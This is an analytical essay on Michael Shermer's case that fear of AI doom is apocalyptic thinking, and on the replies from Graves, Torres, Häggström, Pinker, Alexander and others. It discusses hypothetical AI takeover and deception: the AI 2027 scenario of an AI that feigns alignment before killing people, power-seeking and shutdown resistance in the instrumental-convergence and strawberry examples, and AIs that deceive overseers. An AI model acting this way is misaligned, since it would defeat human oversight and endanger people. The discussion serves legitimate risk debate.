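# Michael Shermer's "Apocalypse AI": The Case That Fear of AI Doom Is Apocalyptic Thinking

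## What Shermer argued in 2017 and what he has said since

Michael Shermer is an American science writer and historian of science, and the founding publisher of Skeptic, a magazine that investigates pseudoscientific and supernatural claims. He wrote a monthly column for Scientific American from 2001 to early 2019. In his March 2017 column, he argued against the fear that artificial intelligence (AI) might destroy humanity.

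Shermer (2017) opened *Apocalypse A.I.* with three famous people who had voiced fears about AI. In 2014 Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, recommended the book Superintelligence by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and described AI as "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The same year, the cosmologist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, also said he was worried.

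A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend. Most of the people Shermer was answering feared a superintelligence that its makers had failed to align.

Shermer took two illustrations of the danger from their writings. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in 2008 that physics permits a brain a million times faster than a human one. Such a mind would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds and a thousand years of thinking in eight and a half hours, so people who noticed something going wrong would have lost before they could decide to act. The other illustration is Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, a thought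 experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Once it has used up its raw materials, it takes whatever other atoms are within reach, including those in human bodies, and goes on to convert the Earth and then ever larger stretches of space. The AI has no malice, but it is enormously capable and has no values beyond its harmless-sounding goal to hold it back.

### The column

In his one-page magazine reply, Shermer raises four objections. The first is that every doomsday scenario depends on a long chain of conditions, and if any one of them fails, the doom doesn't happen. He takes this chain from a 2014 article by Alan Winfield, a professor of electrical engineering in Bristol. People must succeed in building an AI equal to a human; the AI must come to understand fully how it works, improve itself into a superintelligence, and then start to consume resources, by accident or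 from malice; and people must fail to pull the plug. Winfield judged the risk improbable, though not impossible, and Shermer agrees.

Shermer next argues that AI has developed much more slowly than forecasters predicted, which leaves time to build in checks at each stage. The premise is his own, but the support he cites all comes from companies that were building AI. Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice a takeover beginning and switch the computers off. Google's DeepMind had developed the concept of an off switch, which it nicknamed the "big red button". Andrew Ng, then a vice president at the Chinese company Baidu, compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars before anyone has set foot there. These sources don't quite support the same conclusion. Schmidt was confident that people would react in time, while Ng thought it was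 too early to worry, a view that would give engineers little reason to design an off switch yet.

Shermer's third objection is that doom stories rest on a false analogy between natural and artificial intelligence. He draws on the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, who argued in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015) that AI dystopias project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. On this view, the urge to dominate is a feature of certain animals, and the ability to solve problems can exist without it.

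Shermer's last objection is that a computer that "wants" to turn the world into paperclips would have to have emotions. He quotes the science writer Michael Chorost, who held that any AI with wants would face rewards and punishments, some of them from us. The column leaves half of the argument unstated. In full, the argument is that an AI without feelings wants nothing and so threatens nobody, while people would have a way to influence the behavior of an AI with feelings.

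Shermer mentions earlier prophecies of the end of the world only in his final sentence. He writes that people have plenty of time to build fail-safe systems, given the "zero percent historical success rate" of apocalyptic predictions and the gradual development of AI over the decades. He gives no example of a failed prediction. The idea that fear of AI is apocalyptic thinking appears only in the clause about past predictions, the title and a few uses of "doomsday" and "apocalypse." His conclusion is also milder than his tone suggests, since having plenty of time helps only if somebody uses it to build the fail-safes.

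Scientific American printed Shermer (2017) on page 77 of its March issue under the heading "Apocalypse AI", which likens Musk and Hawking to end-times preachers. The "yet" in the online title, *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, is a concession Shermer never spells out, though it agrees with his closing remark about time. The piece reached online readers first, when the website Edge ran an extract under the online title on 15 February.

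### Earlier versions and the longer essay

Much of the argument was older than the column. In January 2012 Shermer (2012), in *In the Year 9595*, had already expressed doubt about the singularity, the predicted moment when machine intelligence accelerates beyond human control or understanding. He asked whether Watson, the IBM computer that had just beaten the champions of the quiz show Jeopardy!, knew that it had won. The comparison with religion also predated 2017. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier made it at length, and more fully than Shermer's column did, in a November 2014 Edge conversation to which Shermer was a listed respondent. Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, described the expected arrival of superintelligence as "an end of days" and thought that people who had rejected traditional religion were rebuilding it in technical form.

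Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) followed two months later and drew 186 replies, including ones from Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Pinker. Shermer's reply already included the false analogy. It also used the word "protopia," which Wired co-founder Kevin Kelly coined for a future that gets slightly better each year. According to an unsigned summary in Unearned Wisdom's *Book Summaries*, Shermer said that the flying cars people imagined in the 1950s never came, while ordinary cars slowly became safer and smarter, and he expected AI to improve in the same gradual way.

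Skeptic published the long version of Shermer's case in 2017. The magazine's newsletter, Skeptic (2017), featured him on the question on 8 March, and issue 22.2 contained his essay *Why Artificial Intelligence is Not an Existential Threat*. He starts by listing things people have called existential threats, from nuclear war, overpopulation and pandemics to nanotechnology, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump. Several of these are still dangerous, so this is not a list of refuted predictions. He grants that fears of runaway AI go beyond the Golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend, and Frankenstein's monster, but he still counts them as variations on one of the oldest myths, in which humans play God with their technology and lose control of it. He then sorts the debaters into utopians, led by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and dystopians, and places most working AI scientists between the two.

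Skeptic published the essay in a special section, "AI Danger", with an opposing article by Matthew Graves of MIRI. His *Why We Should Be Concerned About Artificial Superintelligence* argues from what very capable systems could do and warns against reading human motives into them. The other main critic is Émile Torres, a writer on existential risk, who replied in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in October 2017. *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* responds to the Skeptic essay rather than the column.

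Shermer committed himself to more in the essay than in the column. In a passage that Torres quotes, he wrote that an "evil" superintelligence would need traits such as vengeance and bellicosity, which he put down to the "mostly male writers" of dystopias. He also quoted more of Pinker, including two sentences missing from the column, in which Pinker says that goals are extraneous to intelligence and that being smart is different from wanting something. These sentences are the best part of Pinker's argument. In the column, Shermer has Pinker suggesting that it is "equally possible" for AI to develop "along female lines", able to solve problems and without any wish to dominate. Pinker's own sentence is more cautious. He found it telling that many techno-prophets do not entertain the possibility.

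### The 2024 article

Shermer returned to the subject in Skeptic on 26 July 2024, about twenty months after the release of ChatGPT. *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia* repeats large parts of the 2017 essay almost word for word, but responds to more recent opponents. In March 2023, Yudkowsky had written in Time that building a superhumanly smart AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. An open letter from the same month, signed by more than 33,000 people, had asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

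The wording has changed from "not an existential threat" in the essay's title to "very likely not" in the corresponding heading. Shermer gives seven reasons, most of which appeared in an earlier form in the column.

| Reason in 2024 | Whom Shermer draws on | Ancestor in the 2017 column |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions are shortcuts that evolution gave to brains of limited speed and size; an AI has no need of them | Himself | The false analogy |
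| Without evolved drives, it will probably never occur to an AI to seize power | Pinker (2015) | The same quotation |
| An AI with misaligned values must be able to want things, and wanting requires feeling | Chorost | Wanting implies emotion |
| An AI with moral emotions could also acquire reciprocity and altruism, since reasoning widens moral concern | The philosopher Peter Singer; Chorost | None |
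| An AI could evolve emotions only if people allowed it, and they would see it coming | Himself | Time to build in checks |
| Doom requires people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI and foolish enough to hand it control untested | Pinker's book Enlightenment Now (2018) | None |
| History has produced nothing like the predicted utopias or dystopias, and even fast technological change has left time for safeguards | Himself | The record of failed predictions; gradual progress |

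Winfield's series of ifs, which led the column, now follows the seventh reason as support. The quotation from Chorost is longer and includes the half of the dilemma that the column left out: an AI cannot want anything until it has feelings, and by the time it can imagine covering the Earth with solar panels, it will have learned that doing so is wrong.

Shermer no longer says that AI has developed more slowly than predicted, and he no longer cites a zero percent success rate. He gives no reason for either omission, though the first claim would have been awkward to repeat after ChatGPT. He still makes both claims in a more general form. He writes that incremental progress is what we see in most technologies, "including and especially AI", a phrase he had used in the 2017 essay. In place of the failed prophecies, he states as a historical fact that science and technology never lead to utopian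 or dystopian societies.

Shermer's description of the fear has also changed a little. In the 2017 essay, he said dystopians feared two things, an amoral AI that destroys us inadvertently and malevolent machines that enslave or exterminate us. In 2024 he tells readers to forget the second, which he calls the Hollywood version, and he drops the passage about evil and male writers. His description is now much closer to what Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written. Oddly, he saves the comparison with religion for Kurzweil's utopians, whose immortality and godlike machines remind him of his own past as a born-again Christian.

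He also concedes that AI is "not risk-free" and recommends a document from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. In it, Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside describe four risks: malicious use, for instance by bioterrorists; a race between companies or nations that pushes them to hand over control to AI; accidents inside the organizations that build AI; and rogue AIs. The last category includes systems that seek power because it is useful for their goals, and systems that deceive their overseers while appearing to be under control. Shermer's second and third reasons are meant to rule out those possibilities, and he never says how he would reconcile them with the document he recommends.

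Shermer is firmer on policy than before. He opposes a pause and the precautionary principle, which requires whoever doubts a grave danger to prove it absent. He objects that nobody can prove there will be no future harm, that the alarm itself does damage, and that people would die because delay would hold back drugs and treatments. He relies on Kelly's case for protopia. A stone hammer can kill somebody or help to build a house, and Kelly regards having that choice, which did not exist before the hammer, as a small net good. Shermer adds up such small gains and ends by urging readers to "unleash the power of artificial intelligence", whereas his 2017 column ended with fail-safe systems. Between 2017 and 2024, his estimate of the risk became more hedged while his advice became bolder, which makes sense only if he thinks the benefits have grown faster than the doubts.

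### The 2026 podcasts

Shermer returned to the question twice in 2026, as an interviewer. His guest on 4 August was Robert Wright, whose book *The God Test* argues that AI is moving faster than most people realize and that self-improving systems could speed it up further. According to the description of *Skeptic*'s *Are We Building a God?*, Shermer pressed him on why a superintelligence would ever seek power, and on whether human extinction is a realistic possibility or "science-fiction doomerism". They also discussed AI deception, bioweapons, cyberattacks and an arms race between the United States and China, much of which was on the list Shermer had recommended two years earlier. His questions to a guest don't establish his own position, though he had been asking the one about power since the column.

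On 27 November Shermer had Pinker on the show for the episode *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (2026). Pinker had earlier been challenged to a public debate for money by the blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, a forecast that includes a scenario in which an AI kills almost everyone in 2030. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, granting that AI's dangers are real but suggesting that doomerism may be counterproductive. Alexander (2026) replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that Pinker's public writing on the topic had been dishonorable. Pinker's long answer, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), came out four days before the podcast.

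The episode's description lists three questions: whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power, what "superintelligence" means, and where the precise-sounding odds of extinction come from. Pinker had answered the first on Edge in 2015, and Shermer had used his answer ever since. The question about odds is newer, since neither the column nor the 2024 article discusses numerical estimates of doom. By Pinker's account, Alexander has put the odds at between one in five and one in three.

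## Do failed doomsdays and long chains of ifs make AI doom improbable?

Shermer makes two arguments that, if sound, would each let a skeptic dismiss the danger of AI without knowing how it works. One is that predictions of the end of the world have always failed. The other is that AI doom depends on so many conditions that they are unlikely to all be met.

### The record of failed predictions

Shermer's line about the record of apocalyptic predictions is an argument from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar past cases. Many people have predicted the end of the world and it is still here, so the next prediction will probably fail too. The strength of this argument depends on which cases are similar. Shermer named none, but a list that accompanies Pinker's chapter in the 2019 book Possible Minds runs from Pandora, Faust and Frankenstein through the population bomb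 and resource depletion to the Y2K bug and "grey goo", a swarm of tiny machines that engulfs everything.

These cases have little in common. Pandora and Frankenstein are stories, so they can't have failed as forecasts. The population bomb was a bad forecast by the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. The Y2K bug was a real software fault that programmers spent years repairing before the date arrived. People still argue about how much damage it would have done otherwise, but the warning prevented at least some of it. The religious prophets include the Millerites, who concluded from the Bible that Christ would return in 1844. Their mistake is poor evidence about what a computer program might do.

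But suppose predictions of AI doom were like the doomsday predictions that failed. We could then estimate the chance that the next one comes true using Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the rule puts the chance of success on the next trial at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With 100 failed predictions and no successes, that is 1/102, or about 1%. The rule never gives zero, because no finite run of failures can show that success is impossible. A 1% chance of human extinction would be alarming by the standards people apply to airliners or nuclear reactors.

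The estimate also depends heavily on how many cases go into it. With a thousand failed prophecies, it is 0.1%. If the only comparable cases are warnings by scientists about a technology they were developing, and there have been eight of those, the rule gives 10%. So anyone using the base rate must first decide what AI resembles, which is the question the argument was supposed to avoid.

If an earlier prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be here to record it. Imagine a thousand planets that each go through ten crises, with an even chance of extinction in every one. On average, about one planet survives, and its historians will write that all ten warnings were false alarms, just as historians would on a planet that was never in danger. Survivors always find that no prediction of their extinction came true, however high the risk was. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and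 Nick Bostrom called this the "anthropic shadow" in 2010.

Philosophers disagree about how much of the evidence this selection effect removes. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen and survives. He could not have observed his own death, yet he has good reason to suspect they meant to miss. Likewise, if there were a thousand safe planets alongside the thousand dangerous ones, nearly all the surviving historians would live on safe ones. On that way of counting, our survival is some evidence that past risks were low.

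Shermer's argument is stronger for lesser catastrophes, which the selection effect doesn't hide. If new technologies had several times killed a tenth of humanity, plenty of people would be left to remember it. No industrial accident has come anywhere near that scale. This record is better evidence for Shermer than failed prophecies are, because it concerns what happens when technologies go wrong. But some warnings about lesser catastrophes have come true. Epidemiologists warned for years about a new respiratory pandemic, and then COVID-19 killed millions of people. A good safety record with earlier machines also counts for less if a superintelligence could do what no earlier machine could, such as work against the people trying to correct it.

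### Doom as a secular religion

The argument also has a psychological version, in which people predict the apocalypse because of how human minds work, with or without evidence. On this view, AI doom is a secular eschatology, a non-religious account of the end of the world that keeps the structure of a religious one. It is fed by negativity bias, people's tendency to give bad events and information more weight than equally strong good ones.

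Shermer has written about both ideas, mostly in other contexts. His Skepticblog post *Apocalypse Redux* (2011) appeared four days before the date the radio preacher Harold Camping had set for Judgment Day. In it, he found the same plot of destruction followed by redemption in religious and secular stories, including Ayn Rand's novel Atlas Shrugged. He argued that people form apocalyptic beliefs for emotional and social reasons and look for arguments afterwards. According to the summary in ReligionLink's *The end is always nigh in the human mind*, he wrote in New Scientist a few weeks later that apocalyptic thinking comes from a desire to bring order to random events.

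In a column on politics, Shermer (2016) blamed the pessimism of politicians and pundits on negativity bias and the news media's preference for bad news. In January 2017, two months before the AI column, he gave a talk, announced in San Diego Reader's *Michael Shermer* as "Doomsday Pessimism", about why people think the world is falling apart when it is getting better. The AI column never mentions negativity bias, and Shermer appears not to have applied it to AI anywhere else. His 2018 book Heavens on Earth discusses the singularity, but as one of several secular hopes of immortality. Pinker, however, connects doom with bias, saying that disaster scenarios are "cheap to play out in the probability-free zone of our imaginations".

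The evidence for negativity bias is good. In 2001, Roy Baumeister and his colleagues reviewed studies from many areas of life and concluded that bad emotions, bad parents and bad feedback affect people more than good ones do. Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman described the same pattern that year. In *Negativity Bias*, Shermer cites their animal examples: rats respond more strongly to unpleasant tastes, and a single taste of noxious food can lead to lasting avoidance. His review of Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* adds an evolutionary explanation. There are more ways for things to go badly than well, and Shermer thinks our psychology still fits the more dangerous world of our ancestors.

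These studies show that bad things grip people, but they are much weaker evidence of how people estimate the odds of something that has never happened. People could underestimate those odds. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that people judge the likelihood of a disaster by how easily they can recall one, so they probably underestimate the risk of extinction, which nobody can recall.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, makes the fullest academic comparison with religion in his 2010 book Apocalyptic AI. He studied popular books by Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and others, and found that they follow the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. A flawed world is about to give way to a perfect one, and people will exchange their mortal bodies for better ones, which in the AI version means copying their minds into machines. The people he wrote about were looking forward to this.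 His work therefore supports Shermer's 2024 comparison of AI utopians with born-again Christians better than it supports the title of the 2017 column. The apocalyptic pattern fits the pessimists only in part. Many of them hope for a splendid future if alignment succeeds, but they don't expect redemption to follow the destruction.

The philosopher Kathleen Stock (2026), in *The cult of AI armageddon*, makes a more political form of the charge against effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. She writes that many of its members believe their intelligence makes them uniquely able to prevent disaster, and hold an ethics that allows the occasional lie for the greater good. She adds that Anthropic, a leading AI company, took millions from the movement's rich supporters. Despite the headline, her argument is more about honesty and money than religion, and it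 is a reason to check what such people say. By contrast, the blogger Alex Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, presumes that the researchers who predict doom are sincere, though he declines to judge whether their predictions are true.

These explanations show how somebody could come to believe in AI doom without good reasons, but they don't show that the reasons for believing in it are bad. Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy. The psychologist Nicholas Christenfeld told Scientific American that people tend to believe their own moment is the critical one. People had that tendency both in 1844, when the Millerites expected the Second Coming, and in August 1945, when the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan, but in 1945 they had good reason for the belief. Still, if people would fear the end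 of the world whether or not it was near, the fact that many fear it is weak evidence that it is near, and we have to assess their arguments instead.

One way to tell a cult from a warning is to look at who believes it. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) contrasts the followers of apocalyptic movements with climate scientists, and treats the number of real experts who share a fear as relevant. Fear of AI doom does fairly well on this test. In a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, over half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. This doesn't show that they are right, because knowing how to build AI doesn't make anyone good at forecasting extinction, and researchers have the same biases as everyone else. But it is hard to dismiss a belief as fringe when over half of the researchers surveyed hold it.

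### Winfield's five conditions

The chain of ifs is a better argument, because it at least concerns what would have to happen. In Winfield's version, doom requires all five of these: human-level AI, self-understanding, self-improvement, a grab for resources and a failure to pull the plug. Pinker made a more general complaint in a comment reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), describing the case for AI doom as a chain of abstract reasoning with one dubious assumption after another.

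Neither Winfield nor Shermer assigned probabilities to the five steps, and the result depends heavily on them. The chance of all five happening is about 3% if each has a 50% chance, and 59% if each has a 90% chance.

| Chance of each step | Two steps | Five steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 17% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 59% | 35% |

The number of steps matters as well, and the person describing the danger partly chooses it. The same danger can be described in two steps, in which AI becomes extremely powerful and then destroys humanity. Someone who is unsure about every step and gives each a 50% chance gets 25% from the short version and 3% from Winfield's.

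The multiplication is valid only if each probability is conditional on the steps before it. For three steps, the formula is P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B). For Winfield's last step, the relevant figure is the chance that people fail to switch off a computer that is already a superintelligence, has begun to take resources, and may have prepared for the attempt. It isn't how often people fail to switch off computers in general, which is almost never. Some steps nearly follow from earlier ones. A reader named Simon commented under Shermer's column that the first two ifs are effectively one, since it would be hard to keep a human-equivalent AI from learning how it works. Merging them doubles the fifty-fifty estimate to 6%. Conditioning can also lower the estimate, for instance if people who had watched a human-level AI misbehave took more precautions with the next one.

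Yudkowsky calls the misuse of such chains the "multiple stage fallacy". People split an event into many stages, give each a moderate probability and multiply these to get a tiny number. He thinks they go wrong because they forget to estimate each stage's probability on the assumption that the earlier stages have happened, are reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 1, and overlook other routes to the same result. His example is an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. An even chance at each gave Trump about 2%. Trump won the nomination. His win alone doesn't refute a 2% forecast, but anything that carried him through the early stages, such as loyal supporters, was also likely to help in the later ones.

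Graves replied to Shermer directly in *Why We Should Be Concerned About Artificial Superintelligence*. He accepts that if any link in his argument is wrong, the whole chain fails. But he says he has argued about destinations, which are disjunctive, meaning that any one of several routes is enough to reach them. Human-level AI might come from better algorithms, faster hardware or copying parts of the brain. If three independent routes each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. He applies the same reasoning to alignment, where many different mistakes in specifying an AI's goals could each lead to conflict with people over resources.

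This weakens Winfield's argument but doesn't refute it. Extra routes make a condition more likely to be met, but all the conditions still have to be met. If each of Winfield's conditions had a second, independent route with an even chance, the probability of each would rise from 50% to 75%, and the probability of all of them from 3% to 24%. The routes also may not be independent. For example, a reliable method of alignment could block many of them at once.

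Graves also concedes, in Shermer's favor, that vivid detail makes a story feel more likely, even though each added detail can only make it less likely. People may think it improbable that the United States and Russia will break off relations within five years. The break seems more probable if they are told that the United States will first shoot down a Russian plane over Syria, although that story requires both events to happen.

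### AI 2027 and the odds of extinction

AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is full of this kind of detail. In its "race" ending, a superintelligent AI waits until people think they have solved alignment. It gives them cures for most diseases and an end to poverty while covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker opens his November 2026 essay with this passage, under the heading "Really? Really?"

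That is a fair criticism of the story. The chance that events will follow this script, down to the dozen weapons and the drones, is close to zero. But a forecaster can give up details like the spray and the drones and still believe that a misaligned superintelligence would find some way to kill people. Alexander's odds, for instance, cover extinction by any route. The harder question for the AI Futures Project is whether its readers would find extinction as plausible if they had the argument without the story.

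Pinker also observes that 2027 was only six weeks away. The forecasters had called it the single most likely year, and their median dates were somewhat later. The most likely year can easily be wrong, just as the most likely score in a soccer match usually doesn't happen. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research in 2027, and the killing comes three years later. Wennerberg reports that in November 2026 the forecasters still expected an AI that could match the work of an AI company's researchers sometime in 2027, if current trends continue.

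If such dates keep slipping, the forecasters will start to resemble the Millerites after all. Valentine (2025), a member of the AI-risk community, anticipated this in *Consider chilling out in 2028*. He proposed that people reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 arrives and the situation feels about the same as it did in 2025. He compared the way people talk about the threat to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever but actually loops. His proposal is a more useful version of Shermer's base rate, because it tracks one group's forecasts about one technology and sets a date for checking them.

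Pinker also objects to the numbers. The economist Tim Harford (2026) discusses several of these estimates in *The problem with P(doom)*, and Wennerberg quotes another. *Making Sense of the Death Race* gives one from Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. These estimates are about different events.

| Who | What the estimate covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans within the next decade | Over 10% |
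| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | "P(doom)", with no deadline | 10% is "not unreasonable" |
| Buck Shlegeris, AI safety researcher | Within a year, misaligned AI leaves you dead, enslaved or unable to live normally | Maybe 20% |
| Shane Legg | Human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" |
| Scott Alexander | AI wipes out humanity, with no date | 20% to 33% |

Robbins's satirical scorecard *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026) quotes Pinker calling such figures "moods with decimal points". Pinker argued in an earlier essay that risk assessment breaks down for very improbable events in complex systems, because nobody can replay history thousands of times and count how often a civilization collapses.

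The usual answer is that these probabilities are subjective and were never meant as frequencies. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* explains that every P(doom) measures how strongly someone believes something given the evidence, although audiences often take it for a measured risk. A person's subjective probabilities have to be consistent with one another, but someone who says 3% and someone who says 30% can both meet that requirement. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here’s Why*, a forum writer reports that their estimate rose from 3.38% to 17.42% in about a year. The decimal places can't mean much if the whole number can move that far. Hinton himself says nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

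So Pinker is right about the precision, but his objection applies to low estimates as much as to high ones. If nobody can put a number on the risk of extinction, Shermer can't justify an estimate of zero, and Winfield's "improbable" also expresses a mood. A government acts on some rough view of the odds whether or not it regulates AI.

Harford describes a more promising approach. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, has AI systems estimate the chances of a range of death tolls, from a thousand upward. The systems put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050, compared with 8.5% by 2050 for a catastrophe from any cause. Nobody will be able to score a forecast of extinction, but people can check the forecasts of smaller disasters as the years pass and judge whether to trust the forecasters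 about larger ones.

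## Does a machine need feelings or human drives to be dangerous?

Winfield's fourth condition is that a superintelligent AI starts to consume resources, by accident or out of malice. Shermer doubts it ever would. He thinks a machine would need feelings or evolved drives to turn against people, and he sees no reason for it to have either.

### The case from emotion

Shermer makes this case most fully in his 2024 article for Skeptic, where he first explains what emotions are for. A human brain has to fit inside a skull that can pass through the mother's pelvis, which limits its speed and capacity. Our ancestors had no time to compute the odds in a dangerous situation, so natural selection gave them emotions as shortcuts. Anger made them fight back, fear made them retreat, and disgust made them get rid of whatever could harm them. A computer has no such limits and doesn't need the shortcuts.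 Shermer can't see why anyone except terrorists would program them in, and he considers that exception a problem with human nature.

Pinker applies similar reasoning to power. He argues that humans have a desire to dominate because our intelligence evolved through natural selection, in which our ancestors competed with one another. An engineer who builds a machine to solve problems does not need to give it that desire.

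Chorost poses a dilemma about wanting in general. He argues that an AI without feelings would want nothing, while one with feelings would have to live among people who can punish it. An AI with feelings would need to bargain for goods in an economy that humans dominate, and it would meet resistance if it behaved badly. So it would have to climb what Peter Singer calls the "escalator of reason". People who start justifying themselves to others find that their reasons apply to everyone, and their moral concern widens.

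These arguments don't fit together well. If goals are separate from intelligence, as Pinker says, then a very intelligent machine might have no wish to dominate, but it might also have no wish to be kind. Singer's escalator depends on better reasoning leading to better values, which conflicts with that separation. Chorost can still rely on punishment, but that works only while people are strong enough to punish the AI, and a superintelligence is frightening because they might not be.

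### Harm without malice

Torres thinks Shermer has the charge of false analogy backwards. Writers on AI risk constantly warn against projecting human psychology onto machines, and one reason they worry is that a mind unlike ours would be hard to predict. Graves gives the same warning in *Why We Should Be Concerned About Artificial Superintelligence*. He expects AI systems to lack aggression and the lust for power, but also empathy, fairness and respect. Like Shermer, he notes that the birth canal limits the size of human brains, and he concludes that machines without that constraint could have much larger and faster minds.

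Torres compares humanity to an ant colony on a building site to show how harm can happen without malice. The builders don't hate the ants, but they want to put houses where the ants live, and they have the bulldozers to do it. A bulldozer also doesn't need feelings to wreck a city if somebody jams its throttle forward.

The bulldozer is a weak example because it isn't pursuing anything and would soon get stuck. A heat-seeking missile is a better one. Torres took it from Olle Häggström, a Swedish probability theorist who replied to Shermer's Skeptic essay on his own blog in September 2017 and later wrote *Artificial general intelligence and the common sense argument* (2021). When the missile detects a warm vehicle slightly to its left, it steers left. By Shermer's reasoning it couldn't do this, because steering toward a victim requires aggression, which a missile lacks.

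"Want" can mean having a feeling, and Chorost may be right that computers don't have it. It can also mean continually adjusting behavior to bring something about, which simple machines like the missile already do. A machine needs only this second kind of wanting to cause harm. But the missile never acquires an aim beyond the one its designers gave it, so it doesn't show that a machine would start collecting resources or resisting its makers.

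Häggström also objects to Shermer's claim that a peaceful AI is "equally possible". Even if a safe outcome is as possible as a dangerous one, the dangerous one could still happen. If the two were equally likely, the chance of the dangerous one could be as high as a half. This objection is a bigger problem for Shermer than for Pinker, whose wording was more cautious.

### The strawberry on the plate

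Pinker and the writers he criticizes agree that goals are separate from intelligence. In Bostrom's version of this idea, the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. The two sides disagree about what a very capable machine would do to pursue a goal that has nothing to do with power. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some means, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, are useful for very different goals.

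Graves explains this with a machine whose only goal is to put a single strawberry on a plate. In standard decision theory, an agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If a strawberry on the plate is worth 1 and every other outcome is worth 0, an action's expected utility is the probability that the strawberry ends up on the plate.

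Suppose putting the strawberry down and stopping works 99% of the time. Checking with a camera might raise this to 99.9%. Seizing the world's computers to simulate every way the machine could be mistaken about the strawberry might raise it to 99.99%. The last plan scores highest because the goal includes no penalty for seizing computers, so the machine needs no greed or ambition to choose it. Computers and energy would also help with almost any other goal, and a shutdown would hinder nearly all of them.

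The obvious remedy is to penalize drastic actions. With a penalty of 0.01, seizing the computers would score 0.9899, well below the camera's score. But nobody has found a good general definition of a big impact on the world. Another remedy is a "satisficer", a system that stops searching once it finds a plan that is good enough, say at 99%. Graves points out that one good-enough plan is to build a second machine that does maximize, which brings the problem back.

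The argument also depends on the machine's ability. If an attempt to seize the computers would probably fail and end in a shutdown, the machine scores better by doing what it was told. Good behavior from a weak system is therefore poor evidence of how a much stronger one would behave.

Shermer has described a version of this argument but hasn't answered it. In his 2024 article he summarizes the filmmaker James Barrat, who thinks a superintelligence would resist being turned off because that would stop it from achieving its directive. That reasoning would apply even to a machine that felt nothing. Yet Shermer's later reasons for skepticism treat wanting as a feeling and assume that danger comes from evolved drives.

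Pinker and Häggström sat on a panel at the European Parliament in October 2017, where Häggström explained how self-preservation could arise without anyone programming it. About twenty minutes later, by Häggström's account, Pinker asked why anyone would be so stupid as to program a machine to preserve itself at all costs. Pinker's advice on the paperclip maximizer was "don't build such stupid systems!" This is good advice, but Häggström objects that nobody yet knows how to follow it reliably.

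### Doubts about instrumental convergence

The strawberry machine is an idealization, and people who take AI risk seriously disagree about how much can be predicted from it. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asked what an agent with randomly chosen desires would do. He found that it would tend to protect its existing desires, leave less to chance and keep more choices open. He found no general tendency to acquire resources, and concluded that the argument at best weakly supports Bostrom's expectation of catastrophe.

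Arepo (2026) is harsher in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*. The forum writer, who claims no expertise, argues that the concept is too murky to have made real predictions, and that even its best interpretation describes AI behavior poorly. Arepo also groups it with other predictions that people made before they had evidence, most of which have failed. Shermer makes a similar base-rate argument, but Arepo's comparison class is much better than Shermer's, which is predictions of the end of the world.

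MIRI still holds the stronger view. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals and that those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones. One reason to expect goal-directed machines is commercial. As Graves notes, the better a system is at making decisions, the more its owner gains by letting it act without a human in the loop.

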